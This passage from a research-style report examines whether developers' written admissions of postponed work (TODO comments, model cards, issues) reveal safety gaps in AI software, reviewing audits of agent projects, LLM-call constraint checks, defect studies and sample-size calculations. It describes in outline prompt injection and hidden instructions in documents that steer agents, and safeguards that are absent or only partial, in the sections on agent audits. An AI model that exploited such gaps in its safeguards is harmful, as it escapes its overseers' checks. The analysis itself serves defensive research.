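| "TODO: raise toxicity threshold, too many false alarms" | A filter on a chatbot's replies | Not a safety admission | The pending change would let more replies through. It may improve the product, but it would not reduce harm. |
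| "TODO: handle other languages" | The same filter | Needs context | If the chatbot replies in other languages, the filter has a gap. If it only replies in English, this is an idea for a feature. |

A search for "safe" and "toxicity" would return three of these comments, none of which is a safety admission, and would miss the two that are. Searching for the four tags would find only one of those two, because the dosage comment has no tag. Some real comments would be easier to classify.

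The last comment is also one that two careful people are likely to classify differently. One might call it a safety admission after finding no language limit in the chatbot's settings, while the other might call it a feature idea because the manual mentions only English.

### What safety lacks

CWE gives security researchers a shared vocabulary. MITRE, which maintains it, has developed it with contributors for 20 years, and *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (MITRE, 2026) lists a current total of 956 weaknesses. Labellers can compare a suspected flaw with a written description and code examples. When the 2026 researchers used those descriptions to judge whether two types of weakness were related, their kappa was 0.67, about twice their kappa for judging whether a comment pointed to a flaw at all. The tasks differ, but written definitions may well explain part of the gap.

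The CWE catalogue has few entries specific to AI. MITRE's April 2026 selection, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, contains 17 weaknesses, 13 of which are common in all kinds of software. The four specific to AI are poor handling of manipulated inputs, unchecked output from generative models, prompt injection (text that causes a model to treat a user's input as the developer's instructions) and badly chosen model settings. The invented comment "TODO: block self-harm instructions" would fit the entry on unchecked output. A missing safety evaluation has no entry, because CWE lists weaknesses in a product and an untested product may have none.

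Even where an entry exists, it may not settle what a project must do for its users. The entry on unchecked output applies when a product does not properly check that outputs match "the intended security, content, or privacy policy", so a project with no content policy has none to violate. A library's maintainers may also believe that application developers should filter outputs, while those developers assume that the library does it.

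A labelling rule could count only work that a project has promised in its documentation or that its maintainers have accepted. Labellers would probably agree more often under this rule, but a project could then lower its count by promising less.

It is also harder to check whether a safety admission describes a real gap. A researcher who doubts a security admission can look for the function in records of known vulnerabilities, or try to exploit it. Some safety admissions are as easy to check. If a function approves every command, testing it with one forbidden command will expose the problem. But checking a comment about a model's behaviour can require hundreds of test prompts and someone to judge the answers. Even if 300 prompts about dosages produced no dangerous replies, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as 1%.

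### Borrowing a catalogue of hazards

Several existing lists could partly fill the gap. The security foundation OWASP publishes a list of ten main risks for applications built on large language models, including "Excessive Agency" (too much autonomy or too many permissions) and "Misinformation". *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) tested the list on 100 security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities). Two labellers reached a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.76. They assigned supply-chain risks to 44% of the advisories, excessive agency to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. Some 37% needed more than one category.

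The OWASP labels recorded how a model contributes to the harm, which the CWE labels left out. That information is often what matters in a safety search. For example, one advisory concerned spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. Its CWE label, code injection, correctly describes the fault in the code but doesn't show that an attacker could reach it through a prompt template.

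Still, an advisory describes a known vulnerability in some detail, so agreement on short comments would probably be lower. The comment "XXX: returns True for now" fits excessive agency and the dosage comment roughly fits misinformation, but no category on the list clearly covers a chatbot that gives accurate instructions for self-harm.

The taxonomy in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* is closer to safety because it covers harm during normal use, without an attacker. Its 33 types include "Destructive Operations", with 134 of the 547 confirmed issues, and "Authorization Bypass", with 100. However, it was built for coding agents and would help little with a medical chatbot. Labellers would also have to infer which type an admission belongs to, because the types describe what an agent did and an admission describes work a developer has not done. For example, they would have to recognise that doing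 the work in "TODO: ask the user first" could prevent a destructive operation.

*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists types of debt such as "Versioning Debt", "Build Debt" and "Overly Simplified Metrics". These names describe the engineering problem but don't indicate whether it could hurt anyone.

Labellers could avoid this problem by recording the hazard and the missing safeguard separately. For "TODO: ask the user first", the hazard would be a destructive operation, a category from the coding-agent taxonomy, and the missing safeguard would be a confirmation step. For the dosage comment, the hazard would be misinformation, from OWASP's list, and the missing safeguard would be an evaluation. Researchers would still have to write the list of safeguards, but it could be short. Two people can also agree more easily on whether a confirmation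 step is missing than on how much harm its absence might cause.

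## Safety gaps that nobody writes down

To find a missing safeguard that nobody has mentioned, someone has to read the project, work out what the software can do, and look for whatever should limit it. Two large studies did this for AI agents in 2026 and found safeguards in most projects, but few tests with hostile input and many checks that covered only part of what could go wrong.

### What reviewers found in 157 agent projects

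*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* covers popular agent projects collected from GitHub in May 2026. Depending on the project, the agent could run commands, edit files or control a browser. Reviewers examined the documentation, code, settings and tests, with some help from a language model to find the relevant parts.

The findings fall into four layers. Execution surfaces are where the agent can act, and safeguards are the mechanisms that limit or monitor its actions. Testing artifacts are the project's tests and evaluations. Risk scenarios are ways ordinary features could combine to cause harm, such as a web page whose text influences a command the agent later runs.

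The table shows how many projects gave the agent each ability and what share of those projects had a given safeguard. A sandbox limits where the agent can act, while permission rules specify which actions it may take.

| What the agent can do | Projects | Safeguard | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | 148 | Approval or authorization | 93% |
| Run commands | 148 | Sandbox | 70% |
| Run commands | 148 | Permission rules | 66% |
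| Read or change files | 153 | Sandbox | 70% |
| Use passwords or other credentials | 155 | Protection against leaks | 64% |
| Control a browser | 119 | Limits on sites and data | 73% |

The reviewers recorded the safeguards they could see but did not test whether they worked. The approval category also includes login checks on a project's API, so a project could count as having this safeguard without asking a person to confirm a command.

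The figures could also make some projects look less safe than they are. In 45 projects the agent could run commands without a visible sandbox, but some users may run the whole program inside a virtual machine, which the repository wouldn't show.

The projects had larger gaps in their tests. Of the 157 projects, 137 (87%) had ordinary software tests, and 95 (61%) had tests related to security or safety, such as checking that an agent can't open a forbidden website. About half had evaluations or similar tests that could reveal a failure over several steps, although this category includes plain benchmarks of how well an agent does its job. Only 8 projects (5%) had adversarial tests, which check how the agent handles hostile input such as a document with hidden instructions.

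Of the projects where the reviewers considered adversarial tests directly relevant, 97.8% had none. That is probably 44 of the 45 projects in which the reviewers had traced a path from untrusted text to an action.

The reviewers settled doubtful cases by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed, so it is unclear how much the counts depend on who did the reading. They describe the risk scenarios as situations that need a closer look, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

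### Whether the safeguards are adequate

An auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from the code to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. Someone who reads the code first may assume its existing checks are the only ones it needs. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, designed a procedure to avoid this. They studied 40 popular agent systems and found 496 places where the program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

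Four AI agents analysed each place in turn. The first described what the request had to achieve, leaving out any checks already in the code. The second, which never saw the code, used this description to list the constraints the program should enforce, and had to give an example of a failure each one would prevent. For instance, if a model chooses the next tool, the program should confirm that the tool was one of those available. The third listed the constraints the code did enforce, and the fourth compared the two lists.

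At 82% of the places, the program ran checks both before the request and after the reply. Yet only 5.3% met every expected constraint, and 63% of all expected constraints were unmet. Usually the program checked the right thing, but only for some inputs or along some routes. Many programs checked that a reply was in the right format but not that the action it proposed was allowed.

Most of these gaps posed little danger. Weng and colleagues followed all 1,697 of them through the code and found 114 (7%) where the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a path to a harmful result. These 114 came from 60 faults, and they managed to trigger 38 of those faults. In each of those cases, a small code change stopped the original attack.

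The 7% may be too low as an estimate of safety gaps. The researchers excluded any gap that only made the output worse, unless it also led to something like an unauthorised action or a loss of service. Under that rule, a medical chatbot that gave the wrong dosage might count as having only a quality problem.

Human reviewers approved nearly all of the agents' work. Their kappa on whether the expected constraints were right was 0.60, compared with 0.34 for the 2026 security admissions. But approving a proposed constraint is easier than thinking of one, so reviewers who wrote their own lists might agree less.

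### What developers disclose in documentation

A developer may also acknowledge a problem in a model card, a short document that describes a model's uses and limits. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, collected 2,347 model cards and introductory "README" files from GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They searched these for words related to ethics, counted each group of near-identical passages once, and removed irrelevant results, which left 265 documents.

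Like keyword searches of code comments, this search returned irrelevant results. In samples of the results, 6% of the GitHub model cards were irrelevant, compared with 36% of those on Hugging Face and 61% of the README files. The word "private", for example, matched mentions of a private discussion channel. The researchers dropped "private" and "disclaimer", which together had produced 46 false matches in the sample and only one relevant document that the other keywords didn't match.

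Most of the ethical content described how a model might misbehave or what people should not use it for. Advice on reducing the risks was scarce and rarely specific enough to follow. A developer who writes "This model may produce biased text" acknowledges a hazard without saying that the project needs a fix or has put one off. The developer may not even have examined the model, since many projects had copied their wording from others.

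The Hugging Face models in the study were among the most downloaded in December 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI. No one seems to have repeated the study with current models. The closest newer work is on software that detects or reduces bias. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 such tools and found that 53% became inactive within three years. A project that relies on an abandoned tool can develop a safety gap without anyone deciding to postpone work.

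### An audit and a text search in the same repository

Nobody appears to have compared the results of an audit with those of a search for safety admissions in the same repository. To see how they might differ, suppose an open-source assistant can read and send email, buy things and run small scripts.

| In the repository | Audit for visible safeguards | Text search |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts run without a sandbox, and no note mentions it | Finds the gap | Misses it |
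| "TODO: ask before sending to a new contact", where no such check exists | Finds the gap | Finds the note |
| An approval function with the comment "XXX: returns True for now" | May count it as a safeguard | Finds the note |
| A maintainer's remark in an issue that the hostile-email tests are off until the next release | May count the tests as present | Finds the remark |
| "TODO: add a spending limit" above a limit that works | Finds the limit | Raises a false alarm |
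| Dangerous advice in a language that nobody has tried | Probably misses it | Misses it |

A careful auditor would notice that the approval function always returns "True". But if the auditor only records whether a safeguard exists, the developer's note is more informative than the audit. A note can also show who knew about the gap and when, which an audit of the code alone can't.

Running both the audit and the text search would also show how many gaps developers leave unwritten. Suppose the audit finds 20 gaps in a repository and the text search finds 6, 4 of which are also in the audit. Developers have then written down 4 of the audit's 20 gaps, or 20%.

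Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area. The formula is

estimated total = (found by audit × found by search) / found by both.

The formula gives 20 × 6 / 4 = 30 gaps here, although the two methods found only 22 between them. It assumes that a gap found by the audit is no more likely than any other to have a note. But auditors and developers probably notice many of the same obvious gaps, so the true total may be higher.

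Researchers could start by searching the 157 agent projects for notes about the gaps. The reviewers recorded which version of each project they read, so researchers could search those same versions.

### Why developers leave problems unrecorded

For *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 experienced staff at a company that writes software for devices. Three said that developers under heavy pressure put off recording a shortcut and then forget it. Three said they might not record a problem they expected to fix soon, and two didn't record problems in old code because nobody would fix them anyway. Others thought recording the problem was a colleague's job, or saw no need because the whole team already knew about it.

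Four interviewees said that developers consider some kinds of debt too unimportant to record, and missing tests were the main example. "I think you more or less know about them", one said. When the researchers ran a detector on the company's comments, issues and commit messages, only 3.7% of the admissions of debt it found were about tests. The interviews suggest that developers often didn't write such gaps down, although the company may have had few missing tests.

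If developers of AI agents have the same habit, a text search would work worst for adversarial testing, where the audit found the largest gap. About 95% of the agent projects had no adversarial tests, and their developers may never have thought to record this.

The interviews also suggest that where developers record a problem depends on what the team intends to do about it. Six people said that large problems go into the issue tracker, and five said that developers open an issue when they plan to fix something. Two said that problems the team has decided not to fix usually stay in code comments. A comment about a missing safeguard may therefore mean that the team has accepted the risk.

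Fear can also keep people from writing things down. Li and colleagues describe a survey by Zampetti and colleagues of 52 industry developers and 49 open-source contributors. The two groups wrote similar kinds of admissions, but fear of taking on responsibilities discouraged industry developers from writing them. The fear may be greater with safety work, because a note could later prove that a company knew about a danger before someone got hurt. Open-source contributors have a different reason for caution, since attackers can read their notes.

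Even a developer who speaks up may not be able to get the problem fixed. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, all software engineers, who were asked about their ethical concerns at work and what they could do about them. Their concerns included privacy and military uses. Insecure jobs and their employers' incentives limited what they could achieve, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. The study didn't examine written notes, so it can't show how many of these concerns ended up in an issue tracker.

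A later survey suggests such concerns are common. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most also said they would knowingly ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position.

Some gaps may go unrecorded because each developer thinks they are someone else's responsibility. Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers about systems assembled from many people's components and, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), found that people took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled. When a library's developers and an application's developers each leave output filtering to the other, neither group has any reason to write "TODO: add a filter".

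### How counting admissions could backfire

The number of safety admissions in a project depends on both its safety and its honesty:

admissions = safety gaps × share of gaps that developers write down.

Suppose a careful project has 10 safety gaps and its developers have written down 8 of them, while another project has 30 gaps and its developers have written down 3. A ranking that favors the fewest written-down gaps would put the second project ahead, although it has three times as many gaps.

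Publishing such a ranking could make matters worse. A project could improve its position most easily by deleting the comments or discussing problems in a private chat instead. The software would be no safer, and the next developer to change the code would lose a warning. A researcher who treated every deleted comment as finished work would mistake this for progress. A manager who judged teams by the length of an internal list of postponed work would create the same incentive.

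Nobody appears to have tested whether developers write fewer admissions when someone counts them. Counting can also help if nobody uses the result to judge people. In the interviews at the device company, five people said seeing the examples and statistics made them more aware of their technical debt.

Counting safeguards instead would let a team raise its score by adding checks that are easy to write, such as format checks on a model's replies. Many of the programs that Weng and colleagues examined had such checks but still failed to meet most of the expected constraints.

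A better measure would be the share of gaps found in an independent audit that the project had already recorded. The careful project would score 80% and the other 10%, and deleting a note about a gap that still existed would lower a project's score. This measure rewards honesty rather than safety, so a report would still have to give the number of gaps alongside it.

A reviewer could ask a team to show that it has closed a gap by providing a test that fails when someone removes the new safeguard. Such a test would be harder to fake than a deleted comment. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* recommends these tests for any route by which an agent can take a high-risk action.

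### When AI writes the code

Developers can only admit to a gap they know about, and those who accept code from an AI tool without fully understanding it may not know that something is missing. Some developers do record their doubts. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments that mentioned AI-generated or AI-suggested work. They found 6,540 different comments, of which 81 also admitted technical debt.

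Of those 81 comments, 17 (21%) were about testing or checking, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code", compared with about 2% in an older collection of ordinary admissions. The sample is small, but the low end of the 95% confidence interval, about 14%, is still well above 2%.

The comparison is still not quite fair. A developer may mention an AI tool in a comment because the code needs checking, while developers who trusted the tool may have left no comment. The researchers also searched only for the four usual tags, so they would have missed an admission such as "Never ran this on dosage questions".

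In 34 of the 81 comments, developers were unsure about code that might have been fine. One wrote that "validators generated by copilot, should be verified". Validators check whether data is acceptable. If these controlled what an agent could do, the comment would be a safety admission, because the project would be relying on a guardrail that nobody had tested.

AI tools can also write the notes. One of the unfinished functions contains the words "TODO created by Gemini", and it isn't clear whether the developer or Gemini wrote them. An AI-generated "TODO" may be accurate, but it doesn't show that any person knew about the missing work or chose to postpone it. A search for safety admissions would need to record who wrote each note, where the version history shows this.

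Developers probably leave no note about most problems in AI-written code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits in which an AI coding tool had left a visible trace. They ran code checkers on the files before and after each change and found 484,366 new problems, mostly minor ones such as unused variables. Of these, 22.7% were still in the latest version of their project.

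The AI-written commits removed slightly more of the minor problems than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The researchers did not compare these commits with commits by people, so this doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

The most common problem was overly broad error handling, where a program catches all errors and may keep running without dealing with them. Usually this just makes faults harder to find. But if the code around a chatbot's output filter does this, the filter could crash and the chatbot could keep sending unfiltered replies. A code checker would report the error handling but not show that it affected a safeguard. If the developer had never noticed the problem, no comment would mention it.

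Reviewers may not notice safety gaps that nobody has written down. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents often wrote new code for something the project could already do, while reviewers reacted neutrally or positively. The paper calls the result "silent technical debt". If the duplicated code contains a permission check, a developer may later fix the original and miss the copy, leaving one route to the same action less protected than the other.

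In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of surveyed developers said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. In separate interviews, 14 of 20 participants said they tested the code, but only four described checking edge cases, the unusual inputs on which a safeguard is most likely to fail.

It is too early to say whether AI tools increase the share of debt that goes unrecorded. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 academic and industry sources on debt in AI-assisted programming and found no standard benchmark for measuring it. To estimate the unrecorded share, someone would have to audit AI-written and human-written code by the same standard, then check how many of the gaps in each were recorded.

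## Whether admitted debt predicts later defects and vulnerabilities

Records of postponed work are most useful if they point to code that later fails. Researchers have good evidence that admissions of debt mark code that is already weak, but mixed evidence that this code later fails more often than similar code without an admission. They have almost no evidence that removing the debt prevents failures. All of this evidence concerns technical debt in general, not admissions about safety.

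### Admissions as a mark of weak code

Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman (2024) made the largest comparison, in *Evidence is All We Need*. They ran SATD Detector on the comments in 774,051 Java methods from 49 projects, then compared methods that had an admission from the start with methods that never had one. In their latest versions, about 60% of the methods with an admission were longer than 10 lines, compared with 20% of the others. Methods with an admission were also more complex and harder to read.

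Earlier studies of whole files found little or no link between comments admitting debt and code quality. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that files are too large a unit. If a 1,000-line file has one such comment, most of the code is unrelated to the comment.

In Chromium, more than 55% of the comments admitting debt corresponded to insecure code, according to a study led by Barbara Russo that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite. The study identified insecure code using rules based on CWE's code examples, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Similar rules flagged 26% of the functions that Mock and colleagues examined, whether or not they contained an admission, so 55% may well be higher than normal. But functions with admissions tend to be longer, and longer functions contain more code that could match the rules, which may explain some of the difference.

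Researchers could already run a better test with the MADE-WIC collection, which includes functions from two existing vulnerability datasets and records which of them have an admission of debt in the comment directly above. They could take functions of the same length and compare how often those with and without an admission had a known vulnerability.

In *Technical debt as an indicator of software security risk*, Siavvas, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2022) studied debt measured by a tool rather than admitted by developers. They ran the code checker SonarQube on 210 Java projects and graded each project's security risk by its number of security alerts per 1,000 lines. They then trained models to predict the grade from SonarQube's other measurements. The best model separated high-risk projects from the rest with an F1 score of 0.89, although only 22 projects were high-risk.

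That score is probably inflated, because the same tool supplied both the predictors and the outcome. The average project had 927 open issues, 30 bugs and 859 "code smells" (signs of poor design), and the model used all three numbers. Subtracting the bugs and smells from the open issues leaves 38 (39 before rounding), which are probably the security alerts themselves, so a model could predict much of the outcome by adding and subtracting its inputs.

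Siavvas and colleagues also predicted vulnerabilities relatively accurately in 2,740 Java classes from the OWASP Benchmark. The labels there did not come from SonarQube, but the benchmark's code was written to test security tools, so the result may not carry over to ordinary projects.

### Bugs in files with admissions

In *Examining the Impact of Self-admitted Technical Debt on Software Quality*, Wehaibi, Shihab and Guerrouj (2016) tested whether files with admitted debt have more bugs. They searched five large projects for Potdar and Shihab's 62 phrases and found at least one in 10% to 20% of the files. For each file, they calculated the share of changes that fixed a defect, identifying fixes mainly by words such as "fix" and "crash" in the commit messages. Using a share instead of a count stops a file from looking worse just because people change it often.

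They compared files using Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a random file with an admission has a higher share of fixes than a random file without one, minus the chance that it has a lower share. Delta runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to be higher. The table also compares the same files before and after the admission appeared, and gives the share of changes that introduced a defect.

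| Project | Delta, files with and without an admission | Delta, after and before the admission | Defect-introducing changes, file with an admission touched | Defect-introducing changes, no such file touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 0.41 | 0.70 | 9% | 27% |
| Hadoop | −0.56 | 0.14 | 5% | 31% |
| Spark | −0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 35% |
| Cassandra | −0.40 | 0.28 | 8% | 25% |
| Tomcat | 0.09 | 0.76 | 5% | 20% |

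In three of the five projects, files with admitted debt tended to have a lower share of fixes than other files. The share rose in all five projects after an admission appeared, but this may just happen as files age, since developers often build a feature first and repair it later. Wehaibi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the debt from a file's natural development. That would have required following files of the same age that had no admission.

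The last two columns are harder to interpret. The researchers traced each fix back to the change that had probably introduced the defect. Changes that touched a file with an admission seemed much less likely to introduce a defect. Chowdhury and colleagues misreport this result as evidence that such changes introduce more bugs.

The result is surprising because these changes were also larger, which gives more chances to make a mistake. The way the percentages were calculated may explain it. The researchers describe them as shares of each group of changes, but in their method section they say only that they divided the defect-introducing changes into two groups. If the percentages are shares of all changes, the lower figures could mean that fewer changes touched a file with an admission.

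Wehaibi and colleagues also concluded that admitted debt makes software harder to change, because changes touching files with admissions involved more files and more lines. Part of this result follows from their definition of a debt-related change, which required only one of the changed files to contain an admission. If 10% of files contain one, a change to a single random file has a 10% chance of qualifying, while a change to ten random files has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Changes to many files would therefore be more likely to count as debt-related even if debt had no effect on the size of changes.

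### Bugs in methods with admissions

Chowdhury and colleagues found a more consistent link when they looked at individual methods in the code. They counted a method as buggy if developers later modified it in a commit that fixed a bug. Commits often mix a fix with unrelated changes, so the researchers repeated the count with stricter rules.

| What counted as a bug fix | Methods with an admission | Methods without | Ratio |
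|---|---|---|---|
| Any commit with a word such as "fix" or "error" | 39.6% | 21.3% | 1.9 |
| Stricter wording, at most five methods changed | 3.5% | 1.1% | 3.2 |
| Stricter wording, only one method changed | 1.2% | 0.46% | 2.6 |

The difference also held when the researchers compared bug rates project by project. This matters because methods in the same project share developers and habits, so 774,051 methods from 49 projects provide much less evidence than the same number of independent methods would.

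This is the best evidence that admissions predict bugs, since the admission came before the fix. However, some of the fixes may resolve the admitted debt itself. Suppose a developer writes "FIXME: crashes on empty input" and a colleague later commits "Fix crash on empty input". The method now counts as buggy, and the admission seems to have predicted the bug, but the developer already knew about it. To test whether admissions predict new failures, researchers would have to exclude fixes for the problems already admitted.

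Most of this evidence comes from conventional software. One of the 49 projects, Weka, is a machine learning toolkit, and 1.4% of its methods contained an admission. Bhatia, OBrien, Selvanayagam and their colleagues measured how common admissions are in machine learning code and how long they last, but these measurements don't show whether that code fails more often. Bug-fix commits may also be a poor measure of failure in machine learning projects. If a model gives worse answers after retraining, the team may correct the data or retrain the model without changing any code.

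### Whether the debt gets more expensive

The debt metaphor implies that postponed work takes more effort to do later. Kamei, Maldonado and colleagues (2016), in *Using Analytics to Quantify the Interest of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, tried to measure this in JMeter, a Java testing tool. They compared each method as it was when the admission appeared with how it was when the admission disappeared, or with the latest version if the admission was still there. If the method had grown from 10 lines to 20, they recorded interest of 100%.

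Of 181 admissions, 44% were in methods that grew, 14% in methods that shrank and 42% in methods that stayed the same length. The median increase among methods that grew was 18%, and a quarter of them grew by at least 50%. The researchers also measured how much other code depended on each method, because changing a widely used method can break more things. By that measure, 42% of admissions accrued interest, meaning that more code came to depend on the method.

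Methods often grow as developers add features, whether or not they contain admitted debt. Kamei and colleagues acknowledge that they need to compare methods containing admitted debt with others in the same project, and that they did not adjust for how long each admission had lasted. Their result shows that repayment may have become harder in a little under half of cases, but it does not show that the debt was the cause.

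### Size, activity and popularity

Admitted debt and bugs can be correlated even if neither affects the other, because a third factor, called a confounder, can make both more likely. The most obvious confounder here is method length, since a longer method has more room for both comments and mistakes.

Chowdhury and colleagues did not adjust their bug comparison for length, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 57.9% of methods longer than 10 lines later needed a fix, compared with 12.2% of shorter ones, whether or not they had an admission. About 60% of the methods with an admission are long, so their bug rate would be

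0.60 × 57.9% + 0.40 × 12.2% ≈ 39.6%.

Only about 20% of the other methods are long, so theirs would be

0.20 × 57.9% + 0.80 × 12.2% ≈ 21.3%.

These are the rates in the first row of the table. The two assumed rates are invented to fit, but they show that length alone could produce the whole gap. Length is less likely to explain the whole gap in the second row. Methods with an admission are three times as likely to be long as those without, so dividing methods into long and short can account for at most a threefold difference, and the actual ratio was 3.2. A finer measure of length might explain the rest.

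Activity can also affect both admitted debt and recorded defects. When many people work on a file, they have more occasions to write a note admitting debt, introduce a bug or fix one. Popular projects also have more users to report bugs and more security researchers looking for vulnerabilities. A neglected project may have no published vulnerabilities because nobody has looked for them.

Researchers could miss a real link between admitted debt and later defects if careful developers both write down more of their shortcuts and test their code better. Files with admissions may then have fewer bugs than average, even though the admitted shortcuts are dangerous.

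A fairer study would record each method's size, age and history when the admission appears, then count the failures that follow. It could fit a model such as

log odds of failure = a + b × admission + c × log(length) + d × earlier changes + e × age + project effect.

Here "admission" is 1 if the method has one and 0 if it doesn't. If b is close to zero, the admission adds little to what the other measurements show. The study should use each method's length at the start because later bug fixes can make a method longer.

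A team can use admitted debt to decide which code to review first without knowing why it correlates with bugs. But if method length explains the correlation, sorting methods by length could give the same benefit and is easier than detecting admissions.

### Whether removing the debt prevents failures

None of these studies tested whether repaying debt makes software fail less. Researchers could test this by comparing admissions that developers removed with those they left, and there are plenty of both. Chowdhury and colleagues found that 61% of the admissions in methods at least two years old were never removed.

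The two groups would differ, though. Developers may repay the most dangerous debt first, which would make the repaid code look worse, or the easiest debt first, which would make it look better.

Researchers would also have to exclude accidental removals of debt comments, because deleted code can no longer fail. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) found in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?* that 20% to 50% of the comments disappeared by accident when developers deleted a whole class or method. Developers acknowledged only 8% of removals in a commit message.

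An experiment would give a clearer answer. A company with a long list of admitted shortcuts could choose half of them at random, fix those first and compare failures between the two halves over the next year. For safety work, the team would have to fix anything urgent straight away and randomise only the rest, so the result would not cover the most serious gaps.

### Records of failures in machine learning software

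Researchers also need a record of failures to test whether safety admissions predict them. For security failures, the best source is GitHub's advisory database. Shifat and colleagues collected 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned components related to large language models. These affected 133 software packages, 84 of them built mainly to run or manage language models. About 65% of the advisories were rated high or critical, and about a fifth of the problems had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

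Each advisory lists the affected packages and versions, so a researcher can often download the vulnerable code and look for admitted debt in it. But the advisories don't indicate whether a language model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to classify the packages by hand.

A project without an advisory may still be vulnerable. Shifat and colleagues cite a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, which found that vulnerabilities often took more than three years to surface. Many projects built on language models are younger than that, so a one-year study would count some vulnerable projects as safe.

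Advisories also leave out much of what safety researchers care about. None of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled concerned misinformation. A chatbot may recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine without having a security flaw for its developers to announce.

The AI Incident Database covers more of these harms. It collects public reports, many from the news, of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Its entries usually name a company or product, which is often not enough to identify the code.

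Suppose a newspaper reports that a pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. To check whether the code contained a relevant admission, a researcher would have to identify the software, find its repository (if public), establish which version was running that day, and determine which part failed. The fault might lie in the pharmacy's own private instructions to the model, or in a model that another company trained. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, the researcher could trace only about 6% of incidents to a version of the code.

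The traceable incidents would also be unrepresentative, because most would come from open projects with good records. Many products may use the same library, so the number of incidents linked to it would depend partly on how many people use it. A fair comparison would need the number of users or requests, which is rarely available in a repository.

### How many repositories a study would need

Serious incidents are probably rare in any one repository, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. In an invented example, 10% of repositories contain a safety admission, and the yearly risk of an incident is 2% in those repositories and 1% in the others. A doubling of risk would be large enough to matter.

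Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The overall risk is 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.1%. The standard calculation for comparing two proportions uses two measures of random variation. If admissions made no difference, the variation would be

0.011 × 0.989 × (1/0.10 + 1/0.90) ≈ 0.121.

With the assumed difference, it would be

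0.02 × 0.98 / 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.90 ≈ 0.207.

The number of repositories needed is then

(1.96 × √0.121 + 0.84 × √0.207)² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 11,300.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. In a study of this size, researchers would expect about 23 incidents among the 1,130 repositories with a safety admission and 102 among the other 10,170.

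Selvanayagam and colleagues compared 477 projects, a large sample for research on admitted debt. Under the same assumed risks, researchers who followed that many projects for a year would expect about one incident among those with safety admissions and four among the rest. A difference of one incident could make admissions look either harmless or very dangerous.

Imperfect data would raise the requirement. If researchers could trace only half of the incidents to a repository, they would need about 22,800 repositories. If they could trace every incident but missed half of the repositories with real safety admissions, and half of the repositories they flagged had none, they would need about 52,000. Adjusting for size and popularity would usually require even more.

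Researchers could reduce the work by starting with repositories that have had an incident and comparing them with similar ones that have not. This is a case-control study, a design medical researchers often use for rare diseases. Under the original assumptions, about 18% of the affected repositories would have had a safety admission beforehand, compared with 10% of the others. Detecting that difference would take about 280 repositories in each group.

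The researchers could match the two groups by size, age and popularity. They would need to search the code as it was before each incident, and the people labelling the comments shouldn't know which repositories were affected. Finding enough cases could be difficult, even if every published advisory counted as an incident. Shifat and colleagues found only 84 packages built mainly around language models in about a year of advisories, so a study would need several years of records or a broader range of software.

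## Incidents in which the postponed work was already on record

A statistical study needs many failures, but anyone can study a single failure in detail by checking what the developers had written before it happened. Two popular open-source AI projects have enough public history for this. In one, attackers took over thousands of servers through a security gap that users had already reported on the project's forum. In the other, users warned of an equally severe flaw, but nobody has recorded an attack.

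### Ray and the missing access check

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a program over many machines, and companies use it to train and run AI models. A job sent to a Ray cluster (a group of connected machines) runs code on it. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in check on who sent a job, so anyone who could reach the cluster's dashboard over the network could run code there.

An early version of Ray's *Security* page told users to run Ray "on a secure network without public facing ports". The page said this was not always feasible and offered an optional password for one component.

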